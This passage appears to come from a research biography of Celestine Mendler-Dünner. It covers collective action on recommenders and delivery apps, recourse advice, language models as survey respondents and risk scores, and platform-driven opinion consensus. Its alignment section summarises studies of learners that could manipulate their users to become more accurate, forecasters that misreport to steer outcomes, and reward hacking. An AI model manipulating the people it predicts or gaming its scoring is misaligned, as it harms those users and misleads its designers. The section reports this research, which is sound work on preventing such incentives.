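In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) imagined fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist they already own, hoping that the streaming service will recommend the song to other listeners. This strategy requires no hidden marks or false labels. Little-known artists have reason to try it, because 10% of artists receive 80% of recommendations in the study's data.

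Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users and later made public. It takes the opening songs of a playlist and suggests the next ones. They trained it on 980,000 playlists that American Spotify users had created between 2010 and 2017. The service shows only its top few suggestions, so a song that ranks just below them gains nothing. Where fans put the song in a playlist therefore matters a great deal, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner devised two rules for placing it.

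Under one rule, fans place the song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of all tracks in the data appear only once, so a single fan may be enough to determine what the model predicts after such a track. Under the other rule, fans place it directly before the song that is most popular among the collective's playlists, which concentrates their influence on similar listening situations. This rule requires more fans because many other songs compete for the same place.

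They measured success by amplification, the share of test playlists that receive the recommendation divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered. With about 250 altered playlists, or 0.025% of the data, the rare-song rule reached an amplification of up to 25. The song received about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances, but this was still only at most about 0.6% of test playlists (25 times 0.025%). Random placement achieved nothing with a similar number of altered playlists, and putting the song at the same early position in every playlist hardly worked at any number tested. The popular-song rule became effective above 0.1% of the data and reached an amplification of about 10 at 2%.

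These figures assume that the fans know how often every song occurs in the training data, which in practice they would have to estimate. With estimates based on Spotify stream counts scraped in 2024, a collective with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification, and one with 0.1% kept about half. These results are encouraging, given that the counts were at least seven years newer than the playlists.

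The method did little harm to others in these tests. Even when the collective held more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced one that the listener would have wanted. The losses fell on songs of all levels of popularity, no artist appeared to suffer disproportionately, and the fans' own recommendations remained as good as before. But the tests were run offline on stored playlists, so they don't show whether anybody would have listened to the song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also warn that famous artists, or individuals who control many playlists, could use the same method, which would reinforce the inequality it is meant to reduce.

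Fans do organise on this scale. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how they work out together what an algorithm rewards and then coordinate across platforms and cultures. Rival collectives are therefore likely, but the résumé and playlist experiments each had only one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports offline experiments with two, on text classification and recommendation. A group that achieved nearly 100% of its goal alone could fall to nearly 25% when a second group was active, although in other cases the two helped each other. A success bound for a single group is therefore a poor guide when several are active on a platform. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for classification that each group can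 compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. Knowing the odds beforehand matters because people who alter their data may run risks, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) note in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*.

### Refusing low-paid orders

*Decline Now* is based on a campaign by drivers for DoorDash, the American food-delivery company. In 2019 two drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, urged others to refuse any order that paid less than $7. After basic expenses, drivers lost money on nearly a third of orders. They had noticed that when one of them declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents.

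Sigg and colleagues turned this into a combinatorial model, in which the platform follows a fixed rule and does not learn. One order arrives per minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle driver at a base pay of $4. Each refusal adds 25 cents, and the platform offers the order again to a random idle driver, possibly the same one. Members of the campaign accept only when the pay reaches $7, while other drivers accept any price. A delivery takes 30 minutes and costs $3.60 in driving expenses. A member therefore gets an order only if its first 13 offers all go to members. If a fraction q of the idle drivers are members, the chance of this is q¹³, about 25% when q is 0.9 and about 0.01% when q is 0.5.

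Whether drivers earn more by joining depends mainly on how many drivers there are. Thirty are enough to deliver every order. With 30 or fewer, nobody has to compete for work, so members earn $6.80 an hour after expenses and the others 80 cents. With more than 30, drivers outside the campaign can take orders whose price members have already pushed up. Suppose there are 60 drivers and 48 join. The other 12 can deliver at most 40% of the orders, which leaves at least 60% for members. By a rough calculation from the model, members then earn about $2.70 an hour and the others about $3. Everyone earns more than the 40 cents they would get if nobody declined orders, but each member would earn slightly more by leaving. If only half join, the other 30 could in principle deliver every order.

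Sigg and colleagues proved that the average driver gains from the campaign, whatever its size. The model's assumptions almost guarantee this, since somebody eventually delivers every order and refusals can only raise the price. The model leaves out customers who cancel, food that goes cold and a company that changes its rule. The large gain when drivers are scarce also depends on the app offering an order again to the driver who has just refused it. If the order always went to someone else, refusing would raise only the next driver's pay.

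Drivers are seldom scarce. Sigg and colleagues cite a count of 200 to 650 ride-hail drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. They suggest that members of a collective work in shifts, so that fewer drivers are available at once. If 60 drivers in a pool of 100 are members and they split into three shifts, 20 members and 40 non-members are active at a time. The members' share of active drivers then falls from 60% to a third. In simulations, large collectives still benefited from working in shifts. However, the model assumes that orders arrive at the same rate all day, whereas real members would have to agree on who doesn't work during busy periods such as dinner.

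The evidence from live platforms is thin. In a test that drivers organised, those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who declined the low-paying ones made $21.15. The test doesn't separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of choosing better orders, which a driver can do alone. A labour activist reported that an offer from the British service Deliveroo rose from £6.04 to £9.20 after 90 minutes of refusals. Higher base pay may not raise drivers' total income. *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that lower tips largely offset the gain after a law set a minimum pay per task.

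### When everyone takes the same advice

People can also change an algorithm together without meaning to. Some systems give rejected applicants advice, called recourse, on what to change before they apply again. If many applicants follow the same advice, the data shift, and the firm's next model may no longer accept people who followed it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), which Mendler-Dünner co-wrote, studies when this happens. In the paper, advice is performatively valid if the updated model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

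Their main example is a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree is a cause of skill, but GitHub activity is an effect, which an applicant can fake with a tool that posts changes every day. Once many do, the activity no longer indicates skill, and the next model stops using it. The résumé collective's planted signal had the opposite result. The collective could write its own labels, so the model learned to rely on the dash, but these applicants can't change whether they are good programmers.

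Advice to acquire a real qualification can also fail. In one constructed case, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the firm accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree. Those applicants have less autonomy, an unobserved trait, so only about 18% of them are qualified even after they get one. If they make up 20% of the new data, the share of qualified people among degree-holders drops to about 43%, and the updated model rejects all degree-holders, including those who already had a degree before the firm gave its advice.

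König and colleagues proved that advice stays valid if neither the model nor the advice uses effects of the quality that the firm wants to predict. This restriction can make the model less accurate, because effects are often good predictors. Under further assumptions about the unobserved factors, it is enough that the advice itself targets only causes. The two most widely used methods do not guarantee this. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change in features that would reverse the decision, and causal recourse recommends the easiest action likely to reverse it. A third method, improvement-focused recourse, recommends the easiest action likely to make the person qualified.

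König and colleagues compared the three methods on five kinds of synthetic data and on a model of college admissions fitted to real records. In the admissions model, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed either of the first two methods by nearly 80%. For people who had followed the third, retraining did not change the acceptance rate in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so that the first two methods would recommend changing effects. The experiment therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, but not how often it does. The third method also requires the firm to know which features are causes, and this is rarely fully known.

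## Language models, public opinion and her views on the risks of AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far simulated people's responses with a formula. Language models can also substitute for people. By 2023 social scientists were trying them as survey respondents, and machine-learning researchers were giving them opinion polls to find out whose views they represent. Mendler-Dünner co-wrote two studies that tested how useful such answers are.

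### Census questions for language models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used the standard method of the time, in which the prompt lists the possible answers as A, B and so on, and the researcher records the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next word. The researcher then treats these probabilities as shares of a population, so a probability of 0.7 for "A. Male" represents a population that is 70% male. They compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans in 2019.

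People's answers are spread much more evenly on some questions than on others. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A given model's answers were about equally spread on both questions, because they depended mostly on the order and labels of the options. Every model favoured the letter A, and many of the smaller ones gave almost no other answer. GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population, depending on which option came first. The researchers suspected that the models favoured A because many English sentences begin with the word "A". When they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common opening, the small models switched to "I".

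To remove these effects, they repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, then gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question or the size of the model. Models further trained to follow instructions gave more varied answers, but this training clearly brought them closer to the census only above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

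This undermines claims about whose opinions a model shares. Suppose one group divides 50–50 on a question and another divides 90–10. A model that answers 50–50 to everything will look more like the first group, though its answers contain no information about either. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that base models best matched people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and that models poorly matched people over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the best-matched income, political and religious groups were also the ones in each category whose answers were closest to an even split, and that people over 65 were the age group furthest from one.

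They also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer taking account of the earlier ones. For every model, a classifier could tell the results from real census records more than 90% of the time. Other researchers had found that GPT-3 did fairly well at the easier task of predicting one of a real person's answers from all the others. So a model can contain useful information about how answers are related and still fail to produce a realistic population.

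### Probabilities about individuals

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models facts about real people and asked about an outcome. The main task was to predict from ten demographic features whether a person earned more than $50,000. People with the same features can have different incomes, so a good answer is a calibrated probability.

The larger models ranked people well. When shown one person above the line and one below it, they gave the higher score to the right person about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million census records and 90% for the best conventional method. But the models' probabilities were inaccurate, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for the logistic regression. Base models gave scores close to 0.5, while instruction-tuned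 models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

These scores came from the probabilities of the letters A and B. Asking for the probability as a number usually helped instruction-tuned models, at a small cost in ranking:

| Instruction-tuned model | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, asked for a number | Pairs ranked correctly, multiple choice | Pairs ranked correctly, asked for a number |
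|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 85% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 86% | 84% |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 86% | 80% |

More worryingly, two of these models gave Black people lower scores than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income, by an average of 0.17 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.13 for Yi 34B. Most of the other models had no such striking gap. All these tests used completed surveys, so the scores could not affect anyone's income. But an employer or lender who acted on the scores could change the outcomes, and Cruz and colleagues warn that calibration provides little information about a score's impact.

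Both studies describe models that are now several generations old. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared ways of obtaining survey answers from newer open models. Format still affected the results, but much less than the choice of model did. Depending on the measure, the largest OLMo model scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than the smallest on the study's regression scale, while labelling the options or reversing their order shifted results by less than 0.3. The finding that size hardly matters, which came from the base models of 2023, therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models.

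### When a platform learns from what people tell each other

*Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) returned to predictions that change people. Earlier work on performative prediction had mostly treated each person's response separately. In theories of social networks, people influence one another, but the platform is usually treated as fixed. The paper combined the two approaches, using Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model of peer influence.

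An opinion in this model is a number between 0 and 1. Each round begins when the platform predicts a person's opinion and recommends content to match. This shifts the person's starting opinion to

start = (1 − b) × innate opinion + b × prediction

where b is the person's susceptibility to the platform. People then talk to their friends, and after each exchange a person's opinion becomes

new opinion = (1 − a) × start + a × average of friends' opinions

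where a is the person's susceptibility to peers. Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains. With "perfect prediction", its next prediction for each person is exactly the opinion that person has just expressed.

Take two people with innate opinions of 0 and 1, who each give weight 0.5 to the other and talk until their opinions settle. Subtracting one person's equation from the other's shows that the final gap is half the starting gap minus half the final gap, so talking reduces any starting gap to a third. Without a platform, they end at 0.33 and 0.67. Now let b be 0.5. The first round again ends with a gap of 0.33, but the platform learns from it, so the next round starts with a gap of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.67, and talking reduces this to 0.22. Further rounds converge to a performatively stable point, where

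gap = (1 − b)/(3 − b)

This is 0.33 at b = 0, 0.20 at b = 0.5 and 0.05 at b = 0.9. The average opinion stays at 0.5 throughout.

The platform in this example only repeats people's opinions back to them. If the two people never influenced each other, perfect prediction would return each person's innate opinion, and the gap would remain 1 for any b below 1. Conversation brings them together, and the platform carries the effect of that conversation into the next round. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network where everyone has the same number of friends and the same susceptibilities, a higher b always reduces the variance of opinions. In any connected network where everyone gives some weight to peers and some to their own innate opinion, opinions approach consensus as b approaches 1. The Friedkin–Johnsen model alone predicts lasting disagreement in such a network. But the consensus depends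 on an extreme assumption, because when b is near 1, innate opinions hardly count after the first round.

A platform can also let people influence someone they never talk to. Suppose a third person has an innate opinion of 0 and a b of 0.5. The platform has no data on this person, so it predicts the average opinion of the original pair. That average is 0.5, which moves the third person to 0.25. If both members of the pair had innate opinions of 1, the third person would end at 0.5.

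Peers can likewise spread a platform's deliberate influence. In a hypothetical group of three people who all talk to each other, everyone has an innate opinion of 0 and a peer susceptibility of 0.5. The platform always shows the first person content at 1, and that person accepts it completely. The third person ignores the platform. If the second person also ignores it, the third person's opinion settles at 0.20. If the second person accepts the platform's predictions completely, the third person's opinion settles at 0.30, because the platform keeps reinforcing what the second person has picked up from the first. A study of a single round would miss this extra influence. Wu and colleagues conclude that standard causal designs may underestimate performative power. The concern about the search experiment was the opposite, that short-term effects might overstate Google's long-run power.

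The evidence for all this comes from theory and semi-synthetic simulations. The simulations used 2,163 connected users of the social network Pokec, with opinions about smoking that a program extracted from their profiles. Opinions converged almost completely within 30 rounds, both when the platform predicted opinions perfectly and when it used three cruder methods. One of these methods predicted the average observed opinion for the 20% of users whose opinions the platform could not see. Only the network and the initial opinions came from data. The researchers drew platform susceptibilities from a distribution centred on 0.9 and gave peers about a tenth of the weight, but did not measure either. The model also leaves out people who react against a recommendation or drop friends they disagree with.

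In *How predictions drive consensus*, a popular account from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner go further and say the work exposes "a primary driver of unexplained homogenization observed in networks". That claim needs field evidence, which the paper lists as an important next step. In the popular account, they also propose research on auditing platforms, on training objectives that counteract homogenisation, and on people who use several competing platforms.

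### Her stated views on AI and society

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey Mendler-Dünner published with Hardt in *Statistical Science* in 2025, gives the fullest statement of the purpose of this research. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant prediction about social life is performative to some degree. The degree depends on the power of whoever makes the prediction, meaning their scale, reach and visibility. A traffic service with millions of drivers can redirect traffic, but it loses some of that influence when a competitor enters the market. This link is the basis of performative power, which measures power by the strength of performativity.

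Power of this kind can differ from formal authority, because a prediction has an effect only if somebody acts on it. Wisconsin's dropout labels had the authority of the state, but they may have had no effect.

The survey also proposes judging predictive systems by their performativity, alongside accuracy and computational efficiency. In lending, a default reduces the lender's profit but also impoverishes the borrower, and ordinary training ignores the second effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2018 work by Liu and colleagues, who showed that applying a standard fairness rule to a lender's model may leave a disadvantaged group no better off in the long run than applying none. Measuring a system's performativity does not establish whether its influence is good. A dropout warning is supposed to change the outcome, but equally strong influence by a search engine may be a reason for concern.

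Strong performativity can also benefit the people it affects. Suppose a platform's promotion adds $100 to a seller's revenue, and a signal planted by a collective of sellers gets them promoted 90% of the time. If the signal doesn't affect sales in any other way, members earn on average at least $90 more than they would without promotion. Their gain grows with the platform's influence.

Her individual statements are shorter and more general. On the Cyber Valley podcast in May 2024, she discussed music streaming, recommendations and Google Maps. According to Cyber Valley's summary, she asked whether predictions describe outcomes or shape them, and stressed where AI can fall short in practice. In ELLIS's *Spotlight on Celestine Mendler-Dünner* (2025), she described her aim as "scientific foundations that center society in the study of AI", to support system design, policy guardrails and community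 efforts. When she left for Zurich, ELLIS Institute Tübingen said its academic freedom had let her and her colleagues pursue questions of the common good, not only those with immediate economic value.

The risks in these statements and the survey concern influence, inequality and power over people. Loss of human control over AI and human extinction are not among them, so these sources give no basis for attributing a position on either to her.

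### The same loop in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have studied the same feedback loop because of a different concern. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm will start to improve its score by changing its own inputs. For instance, a recommender could raise its accuracy by making its users more predictable, which researchers in performative prediction would call steering. The incentive to do this can stay hidden in ordinary training and emerge when designers add an outer loop that selects or adjusts the learning algorithm based on its results.

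The earlier illustration, in which a forecast θ makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ, shows the difference. Ordinary retraining settles at 0.6. But the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1θ, so a company that ran many forecasters and kept copying the most accurate would drift towards a forecast of 1, even if nobody intended to influence anything. Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate learners among environments, so that a learner does not benefit from the changes it caused. If people respond with a delay, rotation would score each forecaster on people who had responded to another's forecast, and copying the most accurate would again lead to 0.6.

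Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, studied an expert who is paid for accurate forecasts. The usual payment rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. In their example, an expert paid this way would announce a probability of 1 while believing that the announcement makes the true probability 0.8. For events with two possible outcomes and a limit on the expert's influence, they showed how to design rules under which the best-paid forecast comes as close as desired to one that stays accurate once announced. This is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

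Both lines of research use fixed points, and both recognise that a predictor can become more accurate by manipulating what it predicts. They differ mainly in whether the firm or the predictor is the source of the manipulation. In Mendler-Dünner's work a firm deploys the model, and she studies measurement, competition, regulation and organised users as responses. The alignment papers consider a predictor that might itself learn to manipulate, and try to remove its incentive through training or scoring. Each approach addresses a gap in the other. A firm can still steer people using a predictor that has no incentive to do so, and a regulator who examines only the firm's intentions could miss steering that emerged from training. An honest forecast can also lead to a bad outcome, as with the stable forecast that left 60% of borrowers in default.

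The survey covers this overlap only briefly. It cites Pan and colleagues (2024) on how performativity can encourage reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want and causes harms that accuracy tests do not reveal.

### Equilibria and institutions

A broader objection to performative prediction is that it looks for equilibria when institutions are needed. A lender can stop retraining its model at a stable point, but stability doesn't give a rejected applicant a right to appeal, determine who chooses the loss function, or oblige a school to help the pupils it has labelled.

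This objection applies most strongly to the early theorems on retraining. It applies less to performative power, which is a tool for institutions such as competition authorities, and to the work on collective action, which begins with organised workers. Even there, the mathematics takes the institutions as given. Researchers can use it to estimate how many clicks a platform diverts, but someone else must have the authority to obtain the data and order a remedy.

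Hardt and Mendler-Dünner themselves admit other limits. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose book *An Engine, Not a Camera* lent its title to the search experiment, studied how economic theory changes financial markets when traders apply it. In such cases the theory and its use are performative rather than any particular prediction, so there may be no single deployed model whose effect one could measure. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them, and that change then alters the classification. If pupils and teachers come to understand "at risk" differently because a system has used the label for years, the label no longer means what it did when the records began. A distribution map can show a change in the number of pupils in a category, but only on the assumption that the category itself stays the same.
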